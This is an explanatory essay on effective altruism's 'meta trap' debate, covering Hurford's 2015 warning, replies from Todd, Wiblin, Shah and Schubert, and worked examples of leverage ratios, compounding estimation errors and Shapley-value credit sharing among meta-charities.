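# The Meta Trap: whether effective altruism's movement-building leads to direct help

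## Hurford's 2015 warning and his example of recruiting mentors for student groups

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with their money and time. Its members give to a few charities they judge unusually effective, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and many choose their careers on the same grounds. Some EA organisations help others only indirectly, by raising money for other charities, asking people to pledge part of their income, giving careers advice or setting up student groups. People in the movement call this meta-work, and they call an organisation that mainly does it a meta-charity. Distributing bednets is direct work, or object-level work.

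Peter Hurford used the term "meta trap" for a movement that puts so much into meta-work that the direct work never happens. Hurford, whom forum archives now list as Peter Wildeford, posted "EA risks falling into a 'meta trap'. But we can avoid it." on the Effective Altruism Forum on 25 August 2015. He gave money to meta-charities himself and wrote that he did not think the movement was in the trap yet.

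The case for meta-charity is that it can multiply the good a donation does. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few, estimated very roughly that bednets save a life for about $2,300. Jeff Kaufman (2015) cited this figure to a conference of effective altruists in *Why Global Poverty?*. At that price, a donor who gives $2,300 to the Against Malaria Foundation saves about one life. If a fundraising charity turns each dollar it receives into five dollars for the foundation, giving the $2,300 to the fundraising charity saves about five lives. EA writers call the five a multiplier, or leverage ratio.

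William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, put numbers to this argument around 2012 in *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity*. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to charities that fight extreme poverty, and 80,000 Hours gives careers advice. Volunteers had put time worth about $170,000 into Giving What We Can, which had moved $1.7 million to recommended charities and collected pledges of a further $68 million. MacAskill's team reduced these sums to account for money people would have given anyway, members who would leave, and donations to weaker charities. They estimated that each dollar's worth of volunteer time produced $8 in past donations and $130 in future ones, so about 94% of the claimed return had not yet been given. MacAskill listed several reasons for doubt. The idea was new and little tested, donors might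 put a low value on donations far in the future, and it was unclear why meta-charity was so rare if it worked so well.

Hurford took his worry from the journalist Dylan Matthews, who attended the EA Global conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, which ran from 31 July to 2 August 2015. Matthews wrote about it in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). The article was out by 11 August, the date of a short notice in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). Matthews complained mainly that the movement was turning from global poverty to research on the danger of an AI catastrophe. Hurford picked up a side point, excerpted in the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021). Matthews wrote that "ultimately you have to stop being meta", because a movement that takes meta-charity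 too far gets very good at expanding and not necessarily good at helping people. The introduction to a later collection of Forum posts, *The Meta Trap*, defines the trap in almost the same words.

Hurford developed the remark into five dangers, whose headings Rohin Shah (2016) lists in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*: meta organisations risk having no impact; they risk curling in on themselves; donors can use meta-work as an excuse for not choosing a cause; at some point one has to stop being meta; and well-executed direct work is sometimes the best way to grow the movement.

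Hurford used "meta" more narrowly than many of his readers did. In the comments he agreed that research into which cause is best should count as direct work for his purposes. His main target was what Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours called second-level meta, which promotes effective altruism in general in the hope that the people it reaches will later do direct work. First-level meta promotes a particular opportunity, such as donating to a named charity. Todd (2015), in *Why we need more meta*, objected that most of what people called meta fell outside Hurford's definition. Hurford did not always keep to that definition himself, since his opening examples include fundraisers for the Against Malaria Foundation, which are first-level meta.

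### The mentor plan

In Hurford's example, a donor pays a full-time recruiter to find volunteer mentors for new EA groups at universities. The groups bring students into the movement, and after graduating the students "earn to give", taking jobs in order to donate, in this case to GiveWell's top charities. Hurford admitted that the plan sounds a bit silly and said that he had funded a form of it. He could see its appeal, since someone who persuades two people to give to the Against Malaria Foundation in their place doubles their impact. A student group might produce dozens of donors, and a network of groups many more.

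By Hurford's count, the donor is now five steps away from anyone with malaria, and he describes how the plan could fail along the way. The staff member may be bad at recruiting mentors. The groups may fail to start for reasons unrelated to mentoring, or they may start but produce too few donors. The mentors may also do no better than the staff member would have done by advising the groups full time. This last failure is harder to see, because the students still join and donate even though the mentors have added nothing.

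Hurford uses an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman to explain why people underrate these risks. They described a woman called Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people picked the feminist bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy, and Hurford calls it a classic bias of meta-charity too. Each added step makes a plan sound more impressive but lowers the chance that the whole plan will work.

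Hurford is right about the probabilities. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But the good a donor can expect also depends on how much good the plan does when it works. Suppose a direct gift reliably does one unit of good, and the mentor plan does none if any step fails. The plan then has a higher expected value than the gift if it does more than 1/0.33, or about 3, units of good when it works. A plan that moves ten dollars per dollar when it works, and works a third of the time, has an expected return of a little over three to one. Hurford says explicitly that the plan may have a high expected value and be worth doing, despite its lower chance of success.

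The answer is sensitive to the 80% figure, however. At 60% per step, the chain holds about 8% of the time and needs a multiplier of 13. At 50%, it holds 3% of the time and needs a multiplier of 32. Because overestimates multiply along the chain, a donor who is too hopeful about each step can badly overestimate the chance that the whole chain holds. This would be the real counterpart of the Linda mistake, but Hurford offers no evidence that donors make it. A donor who multiplies the probabilities honestly and still funds the mentors has committed no fallacy.

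Hurford's stronger point is that an extra step may add more risk than leverage. A step that works with probability *p* is worth adding only if, when it works, it multiplies the result by more than 1/*p*. Suppose the staff member could either advise 10 student groups alone or find mentors for 15. If the mentoring has an 80% chance of working, the donor can expect 12 mentored groups, more than the 10 advised directly, so the extra step is worth adding. If the chance is 60%, the donor can expect only 9 and would have done better to fund the advice directly. In both cases the chain as a whole might still beat a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation, so a good overall multiplier does not justify every layer of an organisation.

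A single chain of five links also overstates the danger of getting nothing. Shah points out that a meta organisation often supports many organisations one level down, and they are very unlikely all to fail. In the mentor plan, all the groups share the steps of finding mentors and making them useful, but starting a group, attracting students and getting them to donate happen separately in each place. If each step still has an 80% chance of success and the plan supports ten groups that succeed or fail independently in those last three steps, the chance that at least one group delivers donations is about 64%, against 33% for a single group. The expected amount of good per group is unchanged. Supporting more groups therefore removes some of the risk that made Hurford nervous, and what remains is mostly in the first links, which depend on the one person whose salary the donor is paying.

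### Club Club

At college Hurford used to joke about an imaginary society called Club Club, whose only purpose was to keep itself going. Its meetings would cover how to advertise the club, recruit members and keep them. He wrote that on his grumpier days he worried EA might become Club Club.

Hurford gets there by changing what the student groups in the mentor plan promote. Originally, the groups encourage their members to earn money and give it to GiveWell's charities. In the altered version, they tell members that the group-building project is the best thing anyone could be doing, so they should join it, donate to it and volunteer for it. The result is that groups develop groups that develop more groups.

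A small model with invented numbers shows how this can look like success. Two movements each start with ten recruiters. Every recruiter brings in two people a year, nobody leaves, and recruiting never gets harder. In one movement every newcomer becomes a recruiter, while in the other half of each year's newcomers do direct work.

| End of year | Everyone recruits: recruiters | Everyone recruits: direct workers | Half do direct work: recruiters | Half do direct work: direct workers |
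| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 270 | 0 | 80 | 70 |

On any measure of size the first movement is winning, with 270 members to 150. It has also helped nobody.

Shah, who ran a local EA group and helped coordinate others, did not think this would happen. He thought a meta organisation always leads to direct work, either by helping an organisation that does it or through other organisations in between, unless one of them changes direction fairly drastically. His example is the team at the Centre for Effective Altruism that supported local groups. The groups produced pledges and career changes, the pledges produced donations, and the results could be counted at every level. Shah expected the final benefit to be smaller than people hoped, perhaps much smaller, but not to disappear.

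This is an argument by induction, and it needs a last step. It works for the original mentor plan because students end up giving to GiveWell's charities. In the altered plan, every organisation does what its founders intended, but the chain never reaches direct work because each new recruit has been told that recruiting is the best work there is and acts on it. Hurford is worried about this belief among recruits, while Shah considers the purpose of organisations.

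Still, the complete version of Club Club requires every recruit to take this advice. As long as a fixed share of each year's recruits do direct work or donate, the recruiting leads to some direct help, and Giving What We Can's pledge was a commitment to give to poverty charities. Hurford's evidence that opinion was moving the wrong way was his impression, given in the comments, that the effective altruists he met were far more excited about meta-work than about GiveWell's top charities.

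### When to stop, and what to stop for

People credit Abraham Lincoln with saying that if he had six hours to fell a tree, he would spend four sharpening his axe. Hurford likes the advice but notes that a movement does not know how many hours it has, so it could keep sharpening until time runs out.

This danger can arise even when nobody overrates meta-work. Shah sets it aside as a mere consequence of the others, on the grounds that people who overrate meta-work will do too much of it. But in the model above, a movement made up entirely of recruiters triples every year. At the end of any year, its members could all switch to direct work, or they could wait another year and switch with three times as many people. Waiting looks better by the same factor every year, so members who calculate correctly on the model's assumptions will keep postponing direct work and never start it. In reality,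 recruiting gets harder, which eventually makes waiting less attractive, but nobody can say in advance when.

Effective altruists disagree about whether global poverty, animal welfare or the risk of human extinction deserves most attention. Hurford thought people had mistakenly added meta-work to this list as a further cause, when its purpose is to advance the actual causes. He wrote that people "(including myself)" hide behind gifts to meta-charity, which feel like support for the whole movement and spare the donor the hard work of choosing between causes. He made an exception for donors who fund research into which cause deserves most attention, or who hope to recruit people who will help answer that question.

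A commenter on Shah's post took the opposite view, arguing that meta-work suits donors who do not know which cause is best, because it produces people and money that can go to any cause. The commenter added that overconfidence about causes seemed a bigger problem than indecision. Shah agreed about donors who are still uncertain after thinking about the question for a long time. But he worried about people who take up meta-work because it is easier than thinking the question through, and said this had partly happened to him.

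The reply is good when the resources are flexible, but often they are not. Giving What We Can worked only on global poverty. MacAskill reported that in an early survey of 26 members of 80,000 Hours, 61% planned to give to poverty reduction and 34% to reducing the risk of human extinction. If the money followed those intentions, a donor who cared only about extinction would need a multiplier of about 3 before a gift to 80,000 Hours did more for that cause than a direct donation. A reader of MacAskill's post raised this problem, and MacAskill answered that he expected the multiplier to be high enough even for extinction risk alone. He may have been right, but a donor who gives to meta-charity to avoid choosing a cause in effect accepts the choices of the people the charity recruits.

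The last danger Hurford describes is that a movement focused on outreach may neglect what attracts people in the first place. His example is GiveWell, which for years put little effort into marketing and a great deal into its research. Donors sought it out, including a large foundation. Hurford concludes that doing direct work very well could be one of the best ways to grow. The example only partly supports him, because GiveWell is a research organisation that directs other people's donations, and he acknowledges that many people class it as meta. Its history is good evidence that high-quality work can attract donors more effectively than promotion, but weaker evidence on whether handing out more bednets brings anyone into the movement.

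### Scrutiny and a stake in direct work

One of Hurford's two proposed remedies is to give a plan more scrutiny the more steps it has between the money and the help, asking whether each step adds impact or only another way for the plan to fail. A commenter on his post wanted founders to publish their estimate for each step before launching, and funders to insist on it.

Counting steps is a rough guide, however, because the count depends on who is describing the plan. The Against Malaria Foundation works through partners on the ground, so Hurford conceded that it was technically a meta organisation too. After someone donates, nets still have to be bought, shipped, distributed and hung up by households. But researchers have measured the fall in child deaths from bednets in randomised trials, while nobody had run a trial on mentors for student groups. The steps with the least evidence behind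 them probably deserve the most scrutiny, wherever they fall in the plan.

The other remedy is for more effective altruists to have a substantial stake in direct work. Hurford was aiming to give half of his donations to the best meta-projects he knew and half to GiveWell's top charities. He did not know whether 50% was the right figure, but he hoped it would set an example for the movement. Todd objected that an even split across the movement would have meant far more meta-work than it was then doing.

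Hurford quotes Kaufman in support, who had spoken at the conference Matthews attended and who also tried to divide his efforts 50-50. Kaufman wanted substantial effort to go into growth, but he said it was "not going to work" for a movement to build itself up for years and then turn from an organisation optimised for growth into one optimised for helping.

Which of the two movements in the model does better depends on that claim. At the end of the third year, the movement that only recruited has 270 recruiters. If 70 of them, about a quarter, can move to direct work, it matches the other movement's number of direct workers and still has 200 recruiters, against the other's 80. Recruiting first is then the better plan, apart from the delay in helping anyone. It is the worse plan only if fewer than about a quarter can or will make the change.

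Kaufman asserted that the switch would fail without explaining why. Earlier in the talk, he did say that people succeed when they have good feedback loops and otherwise tend to drift, and that feedback in movement-building is somewhat limited because it is hard to tell what made someone join. A commenter on Shah's post gave a more practical reason, asking whether an EA community would rather have, in ten years' time, people with ten years' experience of meta-work or a biologist, a computer scientist and a lawyer. Recruiters cannot become biologists within a year of the movement deciding that it has grown enough. Some of the people they recruit may already be biologists, which would make the switch easier than Kaufman allows, provided they have kept up their biology.

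Kaufman still supported meta-work. When he looked back on the talk in *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022), he recalled having concluded that building the movement was the highest priority and that some directly valuable work should go on in parallel.

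## Replies from Wiblin, Todd and Schubert on how much meta-work is enough

Before Hurford named the trap, effective altruists were already arguing about where meta-work should stop. On 17 July 2013 Rob Wiblin, who worked at an EA organisation, described an apparently easy way to do better than GiveWell's recommended charities. An organisation that only raised money for those charities would need to raise just over a dollar for each dollar it spent. By 22 July three people had founded one. *Introducing Effective Fundraising, a New EA Org* (2013) supported the idea with an industry estimate that fundraising returns an average of $7 per dollar spent on grant applications and $4 per dollar spent on wealthy donors.

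Alyssa Vance, president of the company MetaMed, objected in a post called "Against Infinite Meta". She asked why, if fundraising turns one dollar into three, people shouldn't raise money for fundraising and get nine, then 27, then 81. She concluded that the threefold figure must be wrong because, in her view, something everyone already does, such as ordinary fundraising, never returns that much.

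Wiblin answered Vance in *In favour of finite meta*, which was written before Hurford's post. He agreed that the tower could not rise forever, but thought Vance's argument went too far because it would mean that nobody should ever raise money for a useful project, even one they were starting themselves. Wiblin attributed the limit to a shortage of donors, since few people are easily persuaded to fund fundraising for fundraising. Suppose a dollar spent asking for bednet money raises $3, but a dollar spent asking for money to pay the fundraisers raises only 50 cents. The second dollar ends up producing $1.50 for bednets, half of what it would have produced one layer down. The tower should then be one layer high, and that layer still raises $3 for each dollar spent.

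### The fixed pool

Vance also argued that fundraising could bring high returns on average even if spending another dollar on it would not. Wiblin accepted this for charities as a whole but not for any single charity, and explained why with a simple model. In the model, donors give a fixed total *D*, charities spend a total *F* on fundraising, and each charity's share of *D* equals its share of *F*.

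If donors give $100 million and charities spend $10 million on fundraising, the average return is ten to one. A small charity that has never raised funds and now spends $10,000 would account for 10,000 of the 10,010,000 dollars spent, so it would receive about $99,900, close to that average. A charity that already did a tenth of all the fundraising would gain about $89,900 from the same $10,000, because it would have received some of that money anyway.

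The small charity's $99,900 comes entirely from other charities, and fundraising has used up another $10,000, so charities as a group are worse off. Wiblin had argued in his original post that this need not matter, since GiveWell's charities use money much better than most. If the other charities do a fraction *v* as much good per dollar, the transfer is worth $99,900 × (1 − *v*) to someone who could have given the $10,000 directly. Fundraising is therefore the better choice if *v* is below about 0.9. If the other charities do half as much good per dollar, the return is about five to one, but if they do 95% as much, the donor should have given directly. An appeal that mostly reaches people who already give to another GiveWell charity could easily fail this test.

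Wiblin thought the model was too optimistic in one respect, because a charity gradually runs out of people who are easy to convince. He expected this to matter little for charities receiving only a few million dollars a year. He also thought the model was too pessimistic in another respect, because more fundraising might increase total giving.

The model also leaves out how rival charities react. In *Why don’t charities spend more on fundraising?* (2012), 80,000 Hours warned that very heavy fundraising could end in destructive competition. If every charity in the example doubled its fundraising spending, the shares would stay the same and the money left for programmes would fall from $90 million to $80 million. One small fundraiser is unlikely to trigger such competition. 80,000 Hours thought that charities were perhaps still fundraising too little, because people judge them by the percentage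 of their budget spent on fundraising and encourage them to keep it low.

Wiblin later added some evidence about the cost of raising the next dollar, an anecdote from Nick Beckstead about a friend who had been a street fundraiser. The friend kept about 10% of what he raised and his company took about 20%, so the charity paid about 30 cents per dollar. Because the charity pays only on commission, the next donation costs it the same as the average one, which is the kind of figure needed to answer Vance's objection. The story is second-hand and covers only one fundraiser, and a reader asked for better evidence. Beckstead expected the scheme to support only one layer of meta-work, since it would be hard to raise money on the street for street fundraising.

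Vance objected more broadly that the world has plenty of money but lacks useful things to do with it. Wiblin replied that running effective charities, finding them and raising money for them are complementary inputs, each with declining returns, so the next dollar should go to whichever is scarcest. If donors are ready to give but no charity is doing good work, the movement needs people to start charities. If good charities exist but donors cannot identify them, it needs researchers. Wiblin thought more fundraising was worthwhile at the time because GiveWell had found good charities that still had room for more money. He conceded that the case for it would disappear once those charities were fully funded or nobody else could be persuaded to give.

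In a 2015 talk at EA Global in San Francisco, Wiblin also made the strongest case he could against movement growth, covering its risks and the effort needed to bring new members up to speed.

### How much meta-work there was

Hurford had not said how the movement's resources were currently divided. Todd took this up on 26 September 2015, a month after Hurford's post, because he kept seeing people cite the post as a reason not to donate to meta-charities. Todd wrote that everyone agreed the movement should not consist entirely of meta-work and that the returns to meta-work would eventually fall. He thought the important questions were what the current balance was and which way it should move.

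He estimated that meta-work took less than 5% of the movement's resources. In 2014, donors gave about $40 million based on GiveWell's recommendations, while spending on meta-work was a couple of million. Todd guessed that the best share was 10–20%. Hurford hoped for a 50-50 split, which would mean a tenfold increase, so Todd could argue for more meta-work and still describe himself as less enthusiastic about it than Hurford. The tenfold figure assumes that the total stays at about $42 million and that about $19 million moves from direct work to meta-work. If direct work kept its $40 million, meta-work would have to grow twentyfold.

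A commenter on Todd's post got a higher figure from their own spreadsheet of budgets. Meta budgets totalled $4.2 million, half of it GiveWell's, compared with $52 million for direct charities. Other readers questioned some of the entries. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning and decision-making, earned about half its revenue from workshops, so its customers were arguably buying a service. The Global Priorities Project advised policymakers, which may count as direct work. The commenter moved such cases to a "grey area" and raised the direct total by $7.8 million to include grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker allied with GiveWell.

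| What the figure counts | Meta-work | Direct work | Meta share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Todd's estimate for 2014 | about $2m | about $40m | about 5% |
| Commenter's first total | $4.2m | $52m | 7.5% |
| Commenter's revised total | $3.2m | $62m | 4.9% |
| Revised total, with the $2.1m grey area as meta-work | $5.3m | $62m | 7.9% |
| Number of donations in the 2014 EA survey | | | 20% |

All the budget figures fall below Todd's 10–20%. They would be lower still on Hurford's definition if GiveWell's research counted as direct work, since removing its $2.1 million from the first total leaves a meta share of under 4%. Todd argued that second-level meta, Hurford's main target, barely existed. He could name one full-time organisation that promoted effective altruism directly, along with volunteers and a few projects such as MacAskill's book. He inferred that Hurford ought to want even more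 growth than he did. Another commenter, however, thought Hurford's arguments applied to any plan with extra points of failure, including the work of 80,000 Hours.

The direct side of the ratio is just as uncertain. Some of the $62 million came from people with no connection to effective altruism. If those donors gave half of it, the revised meta share would be about 9%. The totals also leave out unpaid work, much of which is meta-work, such as running a local group.

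The survey was meant to cover only people who identified as effective altruists, but it recorded the number of donations to each organisation, not their size. A gift of $20 to a meta-charity counted as much as one of $20,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation. One reply suggested that the survey also over-represented people who like meta-work, since many people who give through GiveWell or Giving What We Can would never fill it in.

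Hurford was writing for much the same group as the survey reached. When a critic raised the under-5% figure beneath his post, Hurford called it a fair criticism but said he was advising readers of the Forum, who he thought were more inclined towards meta-charities than other people. The critic replied that Hurford could have been clearer by saying, for instance, that the movement probably needed more meta-work but too many of its most involved members were focused on it. Both claims can be true. If committed members fund recruitment while thousands of GiveWell donors fund bednets, the movement is dividing the labour, and it avoids the meta trap as long as those donors keep giving.

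A snapshot of budgets might still miss a trend. Commenters noticed that the Centre for Effective Altruism was advertising 13 jobs and that GiveWell had grown from 18 staff in March to 30. One said that people who had voted for Hurford's post were worried that organisations kept adding jobs for effective altruists they knew without setting credible limits in advance. Another answered that the movement was growing just as fast, that the Centre would probably hire only six or seven people, and that GiveWell aimed for a budget of 10% of the money it moved each year. GiveWell's target is a good safeguard against Club Club, because an organisation that moved no money to charities would have no budget. The target is harder to apply to a student group or a conference, because their results are hard to measure in dollars.

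### Shares and the next dollar

Todd thought individual donors should try to move the movement's total towards the best share, rather than copy his 10–20% in their own giving. At the time, he thought this meant giving most of their money to meta-work and keeping perhaps 25% for direct work, for the sake of learning and signalling. A commenter pointed out that money given to one category can't go to another, and that meta-work might be below its ideal share while some other category, such as direct work on animal welfare, was further below.

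Another commenter doubted that donors should think about shares at all, and said they should compare the opportunities open to them and choose whichever does the most good with their next dollar. Someone replied that shares help donors compare unlike things, since knowing that a bednet charity and a student group are each good of their kind does not tell a donor how to trade one off against the other. The objector answered that people seemed to arrive at the ideal share by making up a reasonable-looking number.

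The objector is mostly right, and a simple formula loosely based on Wiblin's idea of complementary inputs shows why. Suppose the good a movement does is *M*^*a* × *D*^(1−*a*), where *M* is spending on meta-work, *D* is now spending on direct work, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. Each kind of spending has declining returns, and neither achieves anything without the other. The best share of spending for meta-work is then *a*. If its current share is 5%, the next dollar of meta-work does 19 × *a*/(1−*a*) times as much good as the next dollar of direct work.

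If the best share is 15%, taken as the middle of Todd's range, the next dollar of meta-work would do about 3.4 times as much good as direct work. For an even split to be best, it would have to do 19 times as much. If the best share were only 3%, it would do about 0.6 times as much, and a movement at 5% would already be overspending on meta-work. Choosing an ideal share therefore amounts to guessing how much good the next dollar does, which is what the donor wanted to know. The calculation is still useful for testing a proposed share, because few people who are drawn to an even split would accept that the next dollar of meta-work does 19 times as much good.

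Todd did offer evidence that the return was high. He wrote that many meta-charities had decent evidence of past leverage ratios above ten, and that GiveWell, which had spent millions and now had a partner foundation with billions, had a ratio above 1,000. Those ratios cover only money already spent. He also argued that hardly anyone was funding such work, since Americans gave $360 billion a year to charity and only a few million dollars went to EA meta-work. But even if most donors neglect meta-work, it can still have enough money for the few good projects available.

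Some of the difficulty comes from treating meta-work as one thing. In *Meta Trap #3*, a discussion of Hurford's point about indecision over causes, a commenter argued that movement growth and research into causes are as hard to compare as two different causes. A donor persuaded that the movement needs more research doesn't yet have a reason to fund more recruitment, although both would raise the share of funding that goes to meta-work.

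### Schubert and the haste consideration

Stefan Schubert, commenting on Hurford's post, did not really see the danger. He thought people are generally biased against meta-work because direct work usually has more visible effects. He argued that most people once did direct work such as producing food, while most now work on improving how things get done, and that this change has gone along with enormous progress. He thought the real trap was the populist idea that indirect work is not "real work".

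Hurford said he had not considered this argument from history and found it interesting. One weakness of the comparison is that bad meta-work can survive much longer than bad ploughs. Farmers see the harvest and stop buying from a company that makes bad ploughs, but donors to a meta-charity may never learn whether it helped anyone.

Hurford agreed that people in general are biased against meta-work but thought effective altruists leaned towards it. Schubert believed effective altruists were also biased against it, though less than other people, and wanted more data. The 2014 survey could not have settled this, because a preference for meta-work is a bias only if it is stronger than the value of meta-work justifies.

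Schubert accepted that the movement would have to stop working on growth at some point, but for now he gave great weight to the haste consideration. Matt Wage had argued in *The haste consideration* (2012) that resources for improving the world are vastly more valuable the sooner one has them. Ryan Carey reprinted the essay among the movement's introductory readings in *The Effective Altruism Handbook* (2015).

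In 80,000 Hours' *The haste consideration*, Wage estimates that most effective altruists, working full-time, could win over someone at least as effective as themselves in under two years. He then compares a person who does nothing altruistic for two years and as much good as possible afterward with one who spends those two years winning over one recruit and then does nothing more. The second life is at least as good as the first, because Wage stipulates that the recruit will do at least as much good as the recruiter would have. Two years of recruiting now are therefore worth as much as all the later years. Wage concludes that several years of study with no altruistic work are a major drawback of a career.

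The conclusion follows from Wage's assumptions, but they are strong. Wage assumes that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. If the recruit would have joined three years later anyway, the recruiter has given up two years of work to gain three, so the net benefit is one year rather than a lifetime. Wage also assumes that the recruit goes on to do good, which no member of Club Club does.

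The argument also gives no stopping point, since its conclusion stays the same as long as finding a recruit takes under two years. Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, commented on Wage's essay that movement-building could easily be the most important work at the start of a movement. But he thought an organisation would attract people much better if it spent a large part of its time, maybe half, on direct work.

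Hurford told Schubert that he did not think much of the haste consideration. Nine years after Wage's essay, Carey argued in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that hardly anyone in the movement still seemed to believe it. The movement had grown by more than 50% a year around 2010 but by only about 10% a year in 2018–2020. It would double in under two years at the earlier rate but take about seven at the later one.

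Carey's main point was that growth levels off once an idea has reached the people open to it, so early recruiting mostly helps the movement reach full size sooner. For example, a movement might start with 10 members, double every year until it has 320, and then stay there. Starting one year further along that curve would add about 6% to the members' combined years of membership over 20 years. If the doubling never stopped, the same head start would add 100%.

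He had also found that recruits did not keep up when the movement's ideas changed. A commenter replied that recruiting could still be the better choice. Suppose a year of recruiting produces two years of other people's work, the recruiter later discovers a cause ten times as good, and only a quarter of the recruits switch to it. Their half-year of work on the better cause is worth five years on the old one, while the recruiter gave up only one. With these numbers, recruiting does more good as long as more than 5% of recruits switch. Carey said this had changed his thinking a lot, but he still considered recruitment a poor way to deal with uncertainty, because recruits change their views only a little and recruiting takes time the recruiter could have spent thinking.

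He had seen returns fall in his own recruiting too. The recruits who went on to do the most good were among his best friends from school and a local discussion group, and his later recruiting achieved less than his direct work. He came to advise university students not to spend too much time on recruitment, and suggested very roughly a month of full-time work for some and a year for others.

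## How errors multiply in the claimed returns of meta-charities

Part of Todd's case for more meta-work was that many meta-charities had past leverage ratios above ten. In December 2016 Shah gave several reasons why such ratios might be too high. He thought most meta-charities were doing great work and should get more money, but he worried about what would happen later if donors kept funding them based on ratios that left out the downsides.

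### Estimates built on estimates

Shah's main example was again the Centre for Effective Altruism's chapters team, which supported local groups. To work out how much direct help a dollar spent on the team produces, someone has to multiply four estimates: how many active groups the team supports, how many pledges a group produces, how much money a pledge brings in, and how much good the charities do with the money.

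Suppose multiplying four estimates gives a return of 20:1. If each estimate is 50% too high, the product is about 5 times too high (1.5⁴), and the true ratio is about 4:1. If each estimate is double what it should be, the product is 16 times too high and the true ratio is 1.25:1, hardly better than giving directly.

Errors in opposite directions would at least partly cancel. If two estimates were too high by half and two were too low by a third, the final figure would be right. But Shah thought the errors might well be in the same direction, because organisations may be overconfident about their own results and the people who start meta-charities are those most inclined to believe in them. He added that the errors build up only in claims about the final benefit. If the chapters team reports only the number of pledges it brought in, that figure doesn't depend on the value of a pledge.

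Supporting many groups makes it unlikely that the chapters team achieves nothing, but it doesn't correct these errors. If the team overvalues a pledge by half, it does so for every group, so the error doesn't average out.

Shah also described how each part of the chain could do well on its own measure without producing the result the measure stands for:

- The chapters team might count large local groups. A group can become large by holding big speaker events and counting vaguely interested students as members.
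- A local group might count pledges. It could attract students with free food and then put social pressure on them to sign, and many of them might soon drop out.
- Giving What We Can published the number of pledges, the money already donated and the money pledged. It could build its community around people who were already earning, whose donations show up sooner, while students lost touch and never gave. Their pledges would still count towards two of the three totals.
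- The Against Malaria Foundation might aim for a low cost per net and choose places where nets are cheap to distribute over places with far more malaria.

Shah didn't think all this was happening, but he could believe weaker versions of it, and he worried that pledges from local groups were worse than average. The bednet example is also much less serious than the others, because a net in the wrong district still protects someone, unlike a pledge that nobody keeps.

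One of his remedies was for meta-charities to publish individual cases, as 80,000 Hours did with some of the career changes it had caused. These cases let readers see what counts as a "significant plan change". But because the organisation chooses the cases, readers can't tell how typical they are, so the cases are more useful for checking what the metric means than for checking the total.

### Average and marginal returns

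An accurate ratio can still mislead a donor. If a charity raises $900,000 with its first $50,000 and $100,000 with its next $50,000, it has raised an average of ten dollars for each dollar spent. But the second $50,000 raised only two dollars per dollar, so a donor thinking of giving more should expect a return closer to two than to ten.

Shah worried about this more than anything else on his list. The Against Malaria Foundation mostly does one thing, so an extra dollar does about as much good as the one before it. A meta-charity typically runs many activities with the same goal, and an extra dollar usually pays for whichever looks least cost-effective. Shah said he would not be surprised if the next dollar given to Giving What We Can raised less than a dollar under the organisation's pessimistic assumptions, though he called those assumptions "really pessimistic".

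This was also the point on which Shah conceded the most. He had cited an average cost to 80,000 Hours of £1,667 per significant plan change. A commenter from 80,000 Hours replied that the 2016 figure was more like £300, and that extra workshops produced plan changes at about the same cost. The careers guide and workshop had improved, and the fixed costs were now spread over about a million readers a year. Shah admitted that he should have mentioned economies of scale, and in a 2021 review of his post he thought increasing returns were more likely than decreasing ones. The fall in cost per plan change is impressive, but it shows a better return only if the cheaper plan changes are worth about as much as the expensive ones.

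### Sharing the credit for Alice

Several organisations can also count the same result. Shah imagined Alice, who hears about effective altruism from a local group, attends a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, and starts a company because of 80,000 Hours. She then takes both the Giving What We Can pledge and the Founders Pledge, a similar commitment for entrepreneurs. If Alice needed all five organisations, each can truthfully say that the result would not have happened without it.

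Suppose each of the five organisations spent $1,000 and Alice now does $2,000 worth of extra good. Each claims a return of 2:1, but together they have spent $5,000 to produce $2,000, or 40 cents per dollar. Shah made up these numbers as an illustration and suspected that the real combined return was better than 1:1, though lower than each organisation would calculate for itself.

Joey Savoie (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, compared this kind of mistake with one at the World Health Organization in the 1990s. Different groups there estimated the deaths from different diseases, each using its own methods, and some deaths were counted in two or three totals. In one poorer country, the deaths attributed to just four diseases exceeded the country's total deaths. This eventually led to a separate project outside the organisation, the Global Burden of Disease Study, which counted each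 death once.

Another remedy is to change how organisations divide the credit. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) defined an agent's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with them minus the value of the world without them. He argued that this measure fails when several agents are involved, and proposed using the Shapley value from game theory instead. An organisation's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins the effort, taken over every possible order in which the organisations could join one at a time.

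If Alice needs all five organisations, none of the $2,000 appears until the last one joins. Each is last in a fifth of the possible orders, so each gets $400 of credit. These shares add up to $2,000, and an organisation that spent $1,000 for its $400 can see that the joint effort lost money. If Alice counts as a sixth participant, each share falls to about $333.

Suppose instead that any one of the five would have been enough to persuade her. No organisation then has any counterfactual impact, because the other four would have persuaded her without it, so the five claims add up to zero when the true total is $2,000. Each organisation's Shapley value is still $400, since whichever joins first adds the full $2,000. But a funder who knew the costs in advance should now pay for one organisation and get a return of 2:1, whereas they should have paid for none if Alice needed all five. The Shapley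 value divides the credit fairly in both cases, but the funder can't use it to tell which case applies.

Dividing the credit can also lead an organisation to make the wrong choice. If four organisations have already spent their money and Alice still needs the fifth, its $1,000 will produce $2,000. Refusing because its share of the credit is only $400 would waste what the others spent. An organisation that takes the others' decisions as settled should go by its counterfactual impact, while someone who funds all five should compare total cost with total benefit.

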